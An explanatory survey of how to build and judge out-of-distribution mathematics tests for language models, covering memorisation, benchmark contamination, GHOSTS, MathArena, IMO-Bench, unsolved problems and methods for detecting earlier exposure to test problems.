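# Out-of-distribution mathematics tests for language models: changed notation, terse solutions and spoken-style prompts

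## Memorisation, reasoning and the unknown training data

Out-of-distribution mathematics tests are sets of problems that are unlikely to have appeared, in the form given, in a language model's training data. A language model is a program that learns to continue text from an enormous amount of existing text, much of it mathematics from sources such as textbooks, competition archives and homework forums. A model that answers a problem correctly may have worked the answer out, or it may have stored the problem, the answer or a recipe for problems of that type. Evaluators want to know which, but they usually cannot check the training data because many developers keep it secret.

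Benchmarks, the fixed public problem sets on which developers compare models, do little to show whether a model is reasoning or recalling its training data. One of the best known is MATH, a dataset of competition problems with short, unique answers. Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, point out that such answers suit automatic marking, since a program can check the final answer and ignore the working. A model that has memorised an answer therefore gets the same mark as one that works it out.

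One problem in MATH asks for the smallest integer above 1 that is relatively prime to the product of the first 20 positive integers, written 20!. (Two integers are relatively prime if no integer above 1 divides both.) Every prime up to 19 is one of the numbers multiplied, so an integer that shares no factor with 20! can have only prime factors above 19. The smallest such integer is the next prime, 23. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), a paper on splitting tasks into subtasks, includes a similar worked solution that ends by checking that 23 and 20! have no common factor. A model that has memorised the answer can give 23 without any of this reasoning.

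### Three kinds of recall

Text recall means reproducing a stored problem or solution word for word, or nearly so. One way to test for it is to type the opening of the example, stop after "relatively prime to", and let the model continue. Any number could come next. If the model continues with the product of the first 20 positive integers, adds the reminder about greatest common divisors that follows in the original, and then writes out the published solution, it has almost certainly stored the text.

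In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, did so in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer problem set, both scored zero. The Qwen model also exactly completed six of the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but none of the 30 from 2025.

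A fair test has to allow for endings that are easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes a baseline of text the model did not train on, since the model cannot have memorised it. With Wikipedia passages and endings of only ten tokens (words or pieces of words), the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen endings about 24% as often as endings from its training data. Wu and colleagues had no matched baseline, but Llama's 3.8% on the same problems gives a rough idea of how often guessing succeeds, and it is far below 54.6%. The words "nearly so" in the definition also need a cut-off. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes the usual one, which is a threshold on the number of edits needed to turn the model's output into the stored text, divided by the length.

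Answer recall is giving a stored final answer without deriving it. In the example, the model produces 23, perhaps with some plausible working, and would still produce 23 if the 20 were changed to a 30, which makes the right answer 31. Answer recall does not depend on text recall. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying what models retain, distinguishes memorising a passage verbatim from learning a fact in it, and reports that models very often learn facts without memorising any of the documents that contain them. So a model that cannot complete the wording of a problem may still recall its answer.

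Answer recall is harder to detect than text recall. Wu and colleagues also counted how often a model reached the correct answer from a truncated problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of the text, and for 41.2% when given 40%. Some of this is probably answer recall, but recalling the rest of the question and then solving it would produce the same figures. In the example they print, the model first restored the missing text from memory and then wrote out a chain of reasoning to the answer.

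Method recall is applying a stored solution method, whether or not it fits the problem. For the example, the method might be "take the next prime after the last number in the product", which gives 23 and happens to be sound. If the question is instead about the product of the first 20 odd positive integers, 1 to 39, the same method gives 41, but the right answer is 2 because a product of odd numbers is odd.

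Mathematicians routinely use stored methods, so not every use of one by a model is a failure. The problem is one of degree. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, compares a model that has seen three school word problems of a certain style with one that has seen 10,000. The next such problem may require real multi-step reasoning from the first model but only something like "muscle memory" from the second. The guide calls this task contamination and distinguishes it from the more severe case in which the test problems themselves are in the training data.

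A model may also do both. *ReverseMath* (2026), a method for generating problems, cites earlier work suggesting that memorisation and genuine reasoning can coexist in the same model, and that final-answer accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. For example, a model might partly recall that the answer is 23 and use the argument about primes to confirm it.

### Contamination and exposure

Contamination is the presence of test problems, their solutions or close equivalents in training data. Exposure is narrower: whether, and how often, a given problem appeared in a model's training data. The example problem has been on the open web with a worked solution since at least 2015, so the training data of a model trained on web text quite likely includes it, but nobody outside the developer can say how many times.

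MATH as a whole shows strong signs of contamination. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on it for four small open models: 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B, 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct. These scores are better read against the roughly 15% scored by the comparison model, Pythia-1.4B, than as shares of the dataset memorised. The paper also concludes that models solve a substantial fraction of the problems through memorisation. This claim goes further than the scores do, because a model can have stored the wording of a problem and still solve it by reasoning.

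The words "close equivalents" in the definition matter because training data can contain many reworded versions of test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish exact duplicates, which repeat a test item verbatim except for formatting, from semantic duplicates, which share its logical core but are worded differently. Learning to solve a semantic duplicate is enough to solve the test item. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3, covering all of the later training stages and a 1% sample of the initial text. They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in a benchmark from the programming site CodeForces. Developers filter their data for test items, but the usual filters compare strings of characters or words.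 No single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

The team then trained models further on semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. When duplicates made up about four in 10,000 items, roughly their natural rate, accuracy on held-out problems from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. The size of the effect varied considerably between benchmarks, none of which covered mathematics. Competition mathematics also reuses ideas, so a similar result there would not be very surprising.

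Decontamination can also miss exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found that one of Olmo 3's training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, verbatim. The Olmo team had run its own decontamination and reported results on that benchmark. It has since corrected the error, which no outsider could have found in a closed model.

Contamination can also mislead researchers about how to train models. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for each answer, improved Qwen models on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, and only correct rewards steadily improved the results. They attribute the earlier gains to the random rewards helping the model retrieve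 what it had already stored.

### What "out-of-distribution" means when the data are secret

Out-of-distribution means unlike the data a model was trained on. In the classical setting a researcher has a training distribution P and a test distribution Q and can compare them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that this picture is too coarse for present models, because training runs through several stages with different data: general text first, then examples of instructions and responses, then further material such as human preferences between answers. They define an input x as out-of-distribution with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if

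p_k(x) < τ_k,

where p_k(x) is the probability of x in the data of stage k and τ_k is a threshold that the researcher picks.

An input can therefore resemble one part of a model's training data but not another. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction in an odd format, which may resemble the general text but none of the instruction examples. A model that fails on it may have the knowledge but not follow the request. The same can happen with a mathematics problem in an odd format, and a test builder cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to follow the request.

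The larger problem is that p_k may not be known. Wang and colleagues call a distribution fully observable if a representative sample of it is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part are available, and unobservable if there is no sample at all. The initial training data of commercial models are generally partially observable or unobservable. For those models, calling a test "out-of-distribution" is a judgement of likelihood, and test builders who use the term should give their reasons.

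This difficulty was known before ChatGPT appeared. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test whether language systems cope with new material, noted that without the training data it is hard to determine whether test words meant to be novel were new to a large model. Its classification of the differences between training and test data includes a category called "assumed shift". One way to support such an assumption is to measure the overlap where possible. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images as well as text, estimates how far its material overlaps with the training data of open models, finds the overlap low for most of them, and bases its argument about closed models on that result. The inference is reasonable but limited, because developers of closed models may have collected data that developers of open ones did not.

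Judgements of this kind also go out of date. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened in computer vision. An older test distorted photographs with blur, compression artefacts and similar effects, which were new to models trained on small, clean collections. Training sets gathered from the web, however, contain many blurred and badly compressed pictures. It is therefore unclear whether high scores on the old test reflect better generalisation or just familiarity with the distortions.

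### GHOSTS and its three labels

In early 2023, Frieder and colleagues built a dataset called GHOSTS to test whether ChatGPT could help a working mathematician. It has 709 prompts in six subdatasets. The team labelled three of the six for what it called "high out-of-distribution likelihood", and the three-part scheme of unusual encodings, terse solutions and spoken-style prompts comes from these labels.

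| Subdataset | Prompts | Material | Difficulty | Task | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Text | 130 | Exercises from three university textbooks | Undergraduate or graduate | Proofs | None |
| Holes-in-Proofs | 162 | Proofs with parts deleted | Elementary to graduate | Mostly completing proofs | None |
| Olympiad-Problem-Solving | 101 | Arthur Engel's book *Problem-Solving Strategies* | Olympiad | Proofs and puzzles | D2, succinct solution |
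| Symbolic-Integration | 100 | Integrals from an earlier machine-learning dataset | Symbolic calculation | Computation | D1, nontrivial problem encoding |
| MATH | 138 | A sample of the MATH dataset | Elementary to undergraduate | Computation and proofs | None |
| Search-Engine-Aspects | 78 | Questions written by an expert | Undergraduate or graduate | Definitions and named theorems | D3, spoken dialogue |

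The three labels cover 279 prompts, and the other 430 have none.

The team rated every answer by hand on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means the model failed to understand the query, a 2 means it understood but got the answer entirely wrong, and 3, 4 and 5 mean the answer was partly, mostly or completely correct. In an example from the instructions to raters, the question is which primes divide 111 (they are 3 and 37). The reply "8 and 6" earns a 2, and "3 and 6" earns a 3. The team set the pass mark at 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5. Raters also attached codes for types of error, such as a missing proof step or a faulty computation.

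Rating by hand is a real advance on final-answer marking because it can cover proofs, which have no short final answer for a program to check. On a purely computational question, though, a correct number with no working still fits the description of a rating of 5. The method also takes a lot of work (several hundred hours for 1,636 ratings), and raters can still make mistakes. A second assessor reviewed fewer than ten randomly drawn answers per dataset. The instructions wrongly list the prime divisors of 30030 as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, leaving out 13.

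The relatively-prime problem also appears in GHOSTS, among the proofs with holes. The prompt gave the answer, 23, and asked for the missing steps, so recalling the answer would earn no credit. ChatGPT wrote out 20! in full and stated that every number from 2 to 22 shares a factor with it, and that 23 does not. Frieder and colleagues list this response among the three best from that part of the dataset. It is correct, but it asserts the checks without showing them and does not use the fact that 20! is divisible by every prime up to 19.

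The team gave a different kind of reason for each label. For D1, the integrals came from a public dataset that writes them in Polish notation, where the operator comes before the terms it acts on, so a + b becomes + a b. The team converted the integrals to ordinary notation before giving them to ChatGPT, and argued that it was very unlikely to have seen them in that form. The exact strings were probably new to ChatGPT, which is evidence against it having recalled the text. It could still have recalled the methods, since the techniques of integration are in every calculus textbook.

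For D2, the team's reason was that Engel's book gives very short solutions, so a model that only copied one out would not have shown that it grasped the problem. This is an argument about marking. The model may have memorised both the problem and the solution, but repeating the solution would earn it little credit. It is doubtful that this makes an item out-of-distribution in any ordinary sense.

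The team observed that D3's prompts resemble fragments of a mathematical conversation, such as an oral examination, more than a textbook, and judged such fragments unlikely to be well represented in the training data. The phrasing is novel, but the content consists of standard definitions and named theorems, which are about as common as graduate mathematics gets, so a model that can interpret the phrasing can recall the rest.

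The labels work well enough for flagging items that may involve memorisation, but they can't show how unfamiliarity affects a model, because each label belongs to a single subdataset with its own difficulty and type of question. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT averaged 2.51 on the integrals, never scored a 5 on the olympiad problems, and averaged 4.30 on naming objects from their descriptions, against 3.20 over the whole dataset. Olympiad problems are hard and looking up a name is easy, which alone could account for the pattern, so these scores don't show that spoken phrasing helps or that terse solutions hurt. Isolating a label's effect would require comparing each item with an ordinary version matched in everything else, and GHOSTS has no such pairs.

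Frieder and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They counted four levels of difficulty, five types of question and three labels, which makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations, and judged that covering them all by hand was too much for a single research group. GHOSTS covers at most five of the 60. Even all 60 would not have been enough, because they leave out unlabelled items. Adding an ordinary, unlabelled version for each pairing of difficulty and question type raises the count to 4 × 5 × 4 = 80.

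The scores and the judgement of what was new to the models both apply to models of early 2023. Frieder and colleagues published the integrals and the dialogue-style prompts online, but left out the olympiad prompts because of copyright. A model developed today may well have been trained on the published items and their labels. GPT-4, tested on 170 of the prompts, averaged 4.15 and still fell short on graduate-level material.

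Models in late 2026 are far more capable than that. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that the steps are valid. Text recall cannot explain the result, because there was no earlier proof in Claude's training data. The same model may still be recalling the answer from its training data when it answers 23 to an old competition problem.

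## Choosing source problems and checking for earlier exposure

A test builder first chooses source problems that the model is unlikely to have been trained on, and then looks for evidence that it was trained on them. The builder can choose from six kinds of source, which differ in cost, in the risk that problems leak into training data and in how much work they take to grade.

| Source | Cost of obtaining problems | Leak risk | Grading burden |
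|---|---|---|---|
| Public problem sets | Almost none | Very high | Low if answers are short |
| Books that exist only on paper or as scans | Typing and checking each problem | Uncertain | Varies with the book's solutions |
| Competitions held after the model's release | Low, but the supply is small | Low at first, then rising | Low for final answers, high for proofs |
| Public problems altered by experts | Expert time for each problem | Moderate, since the originals are public | Low for short answers |
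| Newly written problems | High | Low while they stay private | Low for final answers, high for proofs |
| Unsolved problems | Low | No stored proof, if nobody has solved them | Very high |

### Public problem sets and scanned books

Public problem sets are free, and most of their problems have short answers that a program can mark, but they are also the problems a model is most likely to have seen. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much earlier exposure affects scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) by comparing models' results on the 2024 and 2025 exams. Because one exam may be harder than the other, the team matched human contestants' scores at each percentile in 2024 with those at the same percentile in 2025, and drew a line through the matches. A model with no special knowledge of either exam should score near that line.

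Many models scored above it on the 2024 paper, often by 10 to 20 points, and the open model QwQ-Preview-32B by about 40. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a harder and less famous high school tournament. Balunovic and colleagues think developers are less likely to have trained on HMMT problems. If they are right, a test builder who has to use public problems should prefer obscure competitions to famous ones. However, the comparison uses scores on whole papers, so it doesn't show which problems a model had stored or in what form.

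A model may have seen a book's problems in training even if the book exists only on paper or as page images. Such books are less likely to be collected by web crawlers, which gather text, because a page image contains no text until someone runs character recognition on it. But developers can run character recognition themselves, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have. Olympiad books also take many of their problems from past competitions, so the same problem may be on a forum in slightly different words.

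Using books also takes more work than it seems to. The builder has to type every problem, check the formulas for copying errors and often keep the typed problems private because the book is in copyright. Frieder and colleagues withheld the prompts they took from Engel's olympiad book for this reason, which makes that part of GHOSTS hard for others to repeat. Taking problems from print-only books gives some reason to expect that a model will recall less of their text, but almost no reason to expect that it will recall less of the methods, which are rarely unique to one book.

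### Problems newer than the model

A competition's date is better evidence about earlier exposure than a guess about scanning. If a competition took place after a developer released a model, the model cannot have trained on the competition's own text. Developers often state a training cutoff, the date of the latest material in the training data, but outsiders cannot check it. The release date is public and comes later than the cutoff, so Balunovic and colleagues use it instead. By late 2025, their benchmark, MathArena, had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. The team tests models within hours or a few days at most of a competition, because a developer could in principle update a hosted model with the new problems. The MathArena leaderboard flags every model released after the competition.

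The experiments cost about $2,000 in fees to model providers. Grading final answers is mostly automatic. A program converts each answer into a symbolic expression and compares it with the correct one, a language model judges the same answer separately, and a person checks the cases where the two disagree. Grading proofs takes far more work. Expert graders write a marking scheme, and two of them independently mark each anonymised solution. For the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), six models each produced four answers to each of six problems, which makes 144 proofs and 288 markings. GPT-5's 24 answers cost about $200 to generate, because the model wrote 32 attempts and picked the best.

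Competitions are small, so the scores are uncertain. Balunovic and colleagues compute a 95% margin of error that amounts to

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N),

where p is the model's accuracy and N is the number of answers, four per problem. GPT-5 scored 95% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, so N is 120 and the margin is 3.9 points. The formula treats the four answers to a problem as independent, but a model that solves a problem once will usually solve it again. If the four answers always agreed, N would in effect be 30 and the margin 7.8 points. For a builder who wants to know how a model would do on other problems of the same kind, the true margin is somewhere between the two.

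New problems can also resemble old ones. The MathArena team searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and a Quora question asks in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9(b + 7) − (9b + 7) = 56, b + 7 must divide 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the sum is 70. A model that had trained on an answer to the Quora question would only have to translate the notation and add. Most of the problems with similar versions online were easy, and the team judged that they did not affect the overall results. Still, they show that a problem's date rules out little beyond recall of its exact wording.

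The supply of hard competitions may also run out. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over the four final-answer competitions of 2025, and the team expected such competitions to stop distinguishing between the best models, possibly as early as 2026. One alternative is to alter old problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes IMO-Bench, a group of benchmarks from Google DeepMind. Its short-answer part contains 400 olympiad problems that experts or language models altered by rewording them, renaming objects, changing numbers, adding irrelevant details or reformulating the whole question.

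One source problem, from Austria in 2017, asks for the maximum of x + y + z when x, y and z are positive and 16xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)². The answer is 4. The altered version substitutes x = a + b − c, y = b + c − a and z = c + a − b, where a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. It also changes a constant, so that the condition becomes

a²b² = 2(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b),

and it asks for the maximum of a + b + c. This is the same sum as before, but the new constant doubles the answer to 8. A model that has stored the answer 4 will get the variant wrong. One that has stored the solution can still use it after undoing the substitution.

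The five models that Luong and colleagues tested on both versions scored 1.8 to 3.5 points lower on the altered one. (The paper's text mentions a gap of up to 11.2% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but the published table shows a drop of 3.5 points overall and at most 6.3 in any subject.) Grok 4 did better on the altered number theory problems, with 80.9% against 78.3%. Some of the alterations make a problem harder, so even these small drops may not be due to memorization.

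Altering a problem takes expert time, because someone has to verify the new answer. Grading then takes little effort. A language model that compared final answers agreed with human graders in 791 of 800 cases. In preparation, Luong and colleagues had rewritten yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess, to ask for a number. The risk that problems leak into training data grows with time, and they expect future models to train on the problems they released.

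Newly written problems have no public original. IMO-Bench includes 18 of them, written by IMO medallists, in the harder half of its proof section. Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's model that uses more computation, earned 76.2% of the points on six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and 11.1% on the 18 new ones. The 11.1% counts three failed queries as zeros, and without them the score is about 13%. Luong and colleagues suggest that some models have overfitted to known competitions. That is plausible, but the new problems may also be harder, and the comparison lacks human scores like those MathArena uses to correct for difficulty.

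Google's best model scored 69.0% and 61.1% on the same two groups. The team had used the benchmark extensively while developing the model, and ran its automatic proof grader on 170 internal systems. Balunovic and colleagues count choosing models by their benchmark scores as an indirect form of contamination, so a developer's result on its own private problems is weaker evidence than the same result from an outsider.

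Good new problems are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions in many subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions. Keeping such a set private protects it, but Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders then cannot verify the results and that the owners may give only some companies access. The problems also don't stay fully private, since anyone who tests a hosted model has to send them to its developer.

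First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, used problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, eleven mathematicians took ten such problems from their own research and gave AI systems a week to solve them. This design is attractive because graders have a proof to compare with, and no model can have trained on it. However, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review, and the company first claimed six solutions before reducing the count to five. The problems can also be used this way only once, since they and their solutions become public afterwards.

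### Unsolved problems

A model cannot have memorized a proof that nobody has found, so unsolved problems are the most unfamiliar source material available. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the computation behind most of the results averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

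Results on this scale leave little doubt that the model can do mathematics that is not in its training data, but a test builder still has to check whether each problem was really unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the standard archive of these problems, pointed out within days that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Kevin Weil, the OpenAI executive who had made the claim, deleted his post.

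People who keep lists of open problems mark a problem as open when they know of no solution, but a proof may still exist in an old journal, in another language or inside a paper on a different subject, and a model may have trained on it. A model with web access may also find the proof during the test, which checking the training data would not reveal. The builder should therefore switch off web access, or at least keep a record of what the model looked up, and have a specialist search the literature for each problem the model solves. For the October 2026 release, this would mean 372 searches.

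A later Erdős result survived this kind of scrutiny. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom signed a paper verifying the result. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model was general-purpose and had no special training for mathematics.

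Even a new proof may consist of a known method that nobody had tried on that problem. Mathematicians publish many such results, and some problems stay open mainly because few people have worked on them. So success on an unsolved problem rules out text recall of a finished proof but not method recall, and how much it shows depends on the problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a benchmark of unsolved problems that the research group sorts into tiers of significance with mathematicians' help. Significance is only a rough guide to whether known methods would solve a problem, but if many specialists have worked on it for decades, the obvious methods have probably failed.

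Grading takes the most work here because there is no reference solution. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page that collects news on AI and academic publishing, reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The company also revised 14 others, and Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suspects that more errors will turn up. If a proof is written in Lean, a computer can check the steps, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

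Failures on unsolved problems are weak evidence about a model's reasoning ability. The model produced no published result on roughly 3,600 of the 4,000 problems, and in any one case the reason may be that it reasons badly or that no mathematician could have solved the problem either. Once a model solves a problem, that problem is no longer a good test for the next model, which can train on the published proof. Developers also use such problems while building their models, as OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* acknowledges. For most test builders, unsolved problems are more useful for showing that a model can go beyond its training data than for measuring how often it does.

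### Searching a training corpus

Whatever the source, a test builder can look for signs of earlier exposure to the problems. The most direct check is to search the training data, which requires a developer's access or a model with an open corpus. In an early example, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Google's mathematical model Minerva had memorised problems from MATH. The researchers, who had trained the model, selected the 100 correctly solved problems on which a mid-sized version's repeated answers agreed most, expecting memorised problems to be among them. They compared each question and answer with every 500-character stretch of the mathematical web pages in the training data, using BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts share. They then read the 250 closest documents. Many came from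 homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems.

This check was careful for its time, but it covered only the web pages, which made up 47.5% of Minerva's mathematical training data. It left out the scientific papers, which made up another 47.5%, and the data used earlier to train the underlying general model. A score based on shared word sequences would also have missed the same problem stated in different words.

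The simplest current searches look for an exact string. The builder removes differences in formatting, searches for a distinctive stretch of each problem and reads the results. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for 13 matching words in a row, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for 50 matching characters. Spiesberger and colleagues tested these and five other methods on pairs of test and training items that they had already identified as duplicates in content. The pairs came from two programming benchmarks, CodeForces and MBPP. On CodeForces they ran only five of the seven methods, which together caught 10.9% of the pairs. On MBPP, all seven together caught 0.57%. Exact search is worth doing because it takes little effort and a hit is conclusive, but finding no hits shows only that nobody copied the problem verbatim.

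Searching a sample weakens a negative result further. Suppose that a corpus contains k copies of a problem and a builder searches a random 1% of it. The probability of missing every copy is about

0.99^k,

which is 90% for ten copies and still 37% for a hundred. A problem would need about 69 copies in the full corpus before a 1% sample had an even chance of containing one.

For a closed model, the test builder can search only a substitute for the training data, such as the web or another model's open corpus. A match makes it more likely that the model saw the problem but doesn't prove it. If the search finds nothing, the model may still have seen the problem in licensed books, purchased data or text that the developer generated with another model.

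### Completing a truncated problem

The completion test described earlier needs no access to the training data. Wu and colleagues carried it out as follows:

1. They cut each problem at 80%, 60% and 40% of its length.
2. They gave the model the opening without any chat formatting and had it choose the most probable next token at every step.
3. They compared the continuation with the real ending, counting exact matches and also computing ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.
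4. They let the model continue writing and checked whether its output contained the correct answer.
5. They repeated the procedure with other models and with problems too recent for the models to have seen.

One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From these words alone, which are 40% of the problem, Qwen2.5-7B continued with the rest of the question, whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and went on to the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B invented a different question about divisors. The percentages of exact completions over whole problem sets were:

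| Problem set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 80% shown | 60% shown | 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AMC | 83 | 55.4 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

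AMC is another US school competition, whose best contestants go on to AIME. The columns for 80% are the least useful, because the last fifth of a problem is often easy to guess. Given the first 80%, both models completed 5% of the problems in LiveMathBench, although those problems were new. At 60% and 40%, the correct guesses disappear on the recent sets, but Qwen still completes many problems from the older ones. Training on mathematics appears to have made the exposure worse, or at least more visible. Given the first 60%, the general model Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of MATH-500, while the version trained on mathematics completed 54.6%.

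LiveMathBench is the clean control. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 2% of LiveMathBench problems, compared with 53.6% of MATH-500 problems. A control should match the suspect set in style and predictability. AIME 2025 is the better match for AIME 2024 because it comes from the same competition, although it has only 30 problems.

The arithmetic problems in Wu and colleagues' training experiments came from a program called RandomCalculation, which combines whole numbers from 0 to 100 with fractions, squares and cubes into expressions of 1 to 20 steps, with 1,000 problems at each length. One five-step example is

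45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which comes to about 8586.000365. Such expressions are new to the model, but they test nothing except careful calculation, so a model's score on them says little about how it would do on uncontaminated competition problems.

If a model completes many old problems but almost no matched new ones, that is strong evidence that it is recalling text. A low completion rate is much weaker evidence against recall, partly because small samples leave a wide margin of error. Zero completions out of 30 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of almost 10%, and zero out of 100 with a rate of about 3%. A model tuned for conversation may also comment on a fragment instead of continuing it, or the model may have stored the problem in different words. Qwen completed none of the AIME 2025 problems from the first 60%, yet similar versions of eight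 of them were on the web. A completion test cannot show whether Qwen had trained on those versions, because their wording differs from the wording being tested. Completion rates also do not measure how much a score depends on memory. In one comparison, models' success at continuing benchmark files did not predict how much their scores fell when testers renamed the variables.

### Looking for reworded equivalents

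To find reworded versions, a search has to compare meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 by splitting about 260 gigabytes of its training text into pieces and running each through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers such that texts with similar content get similar lists. This took about two days on eight high-end processors. They did the same for every benchmark item and computed the cosine similarity between each item u and each training text v,

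cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

Because two texts can be very similar without being equivalent, the team had a language model judge possible duplicates for MBPP and CodeForces. It judged up to 100 candidates per item, taken from the top 0.1% of matches in each of five training datasets. A pair counted as a duplicate if the training text posed the same task, posed a more general one or supplied the insight needed for the test problem. For example, one MBPP item asks for a function that flattens nested lists, and the training data contained a function that does this with different variable names and a different method. Between 60% and 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, compared with almost none at the low end of the similarity range.

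Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but 75.9% had one among the closest 100 in each dataset. A test builder who reads only the top result for each problem would miss most of the problems that have duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against their own labels for 190 pairs. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs labelled exact or equivalent, but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem contained the other. They call their figures lower bounds because of these misses and because they searched only 1% of the initial training text. However, the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates, and with hundreds of candidates per problem, that error rate could produce a false match for almost any problem. A second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these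 errors, but the CodeForces figure could still be somewhat too high or too low. The MBPP figure is more reliable because about 40% of its top matches were duplicates.

The team then tested how such duplicates affect scores. They split a benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original items from both halves. The training examples included step-by-step solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. For comparison, they also trained on exact copies and on texts that were similar to the test items but not duplicates. They tested each model on a control benchmark from a related field to see whether any gain was general.

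The three benchmarks were MBPP, ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, and 250 murder mysteries from MuSR in which the model must choose between two suspects. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Where the team tried several kinds of rewording, the table shows the kind with the highest accuracy on the "seen" half, whose duplicates were in the training data.

| Benchmark | Before training | Exact copies, seen / unseen half | Reworded duplicates, seen / unseen half | Similar non-duplicates | Control, before and after reworded duplicates |
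|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 65.3 to 68.6 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 22.9 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 48.8 | 55.3, 67.0 |

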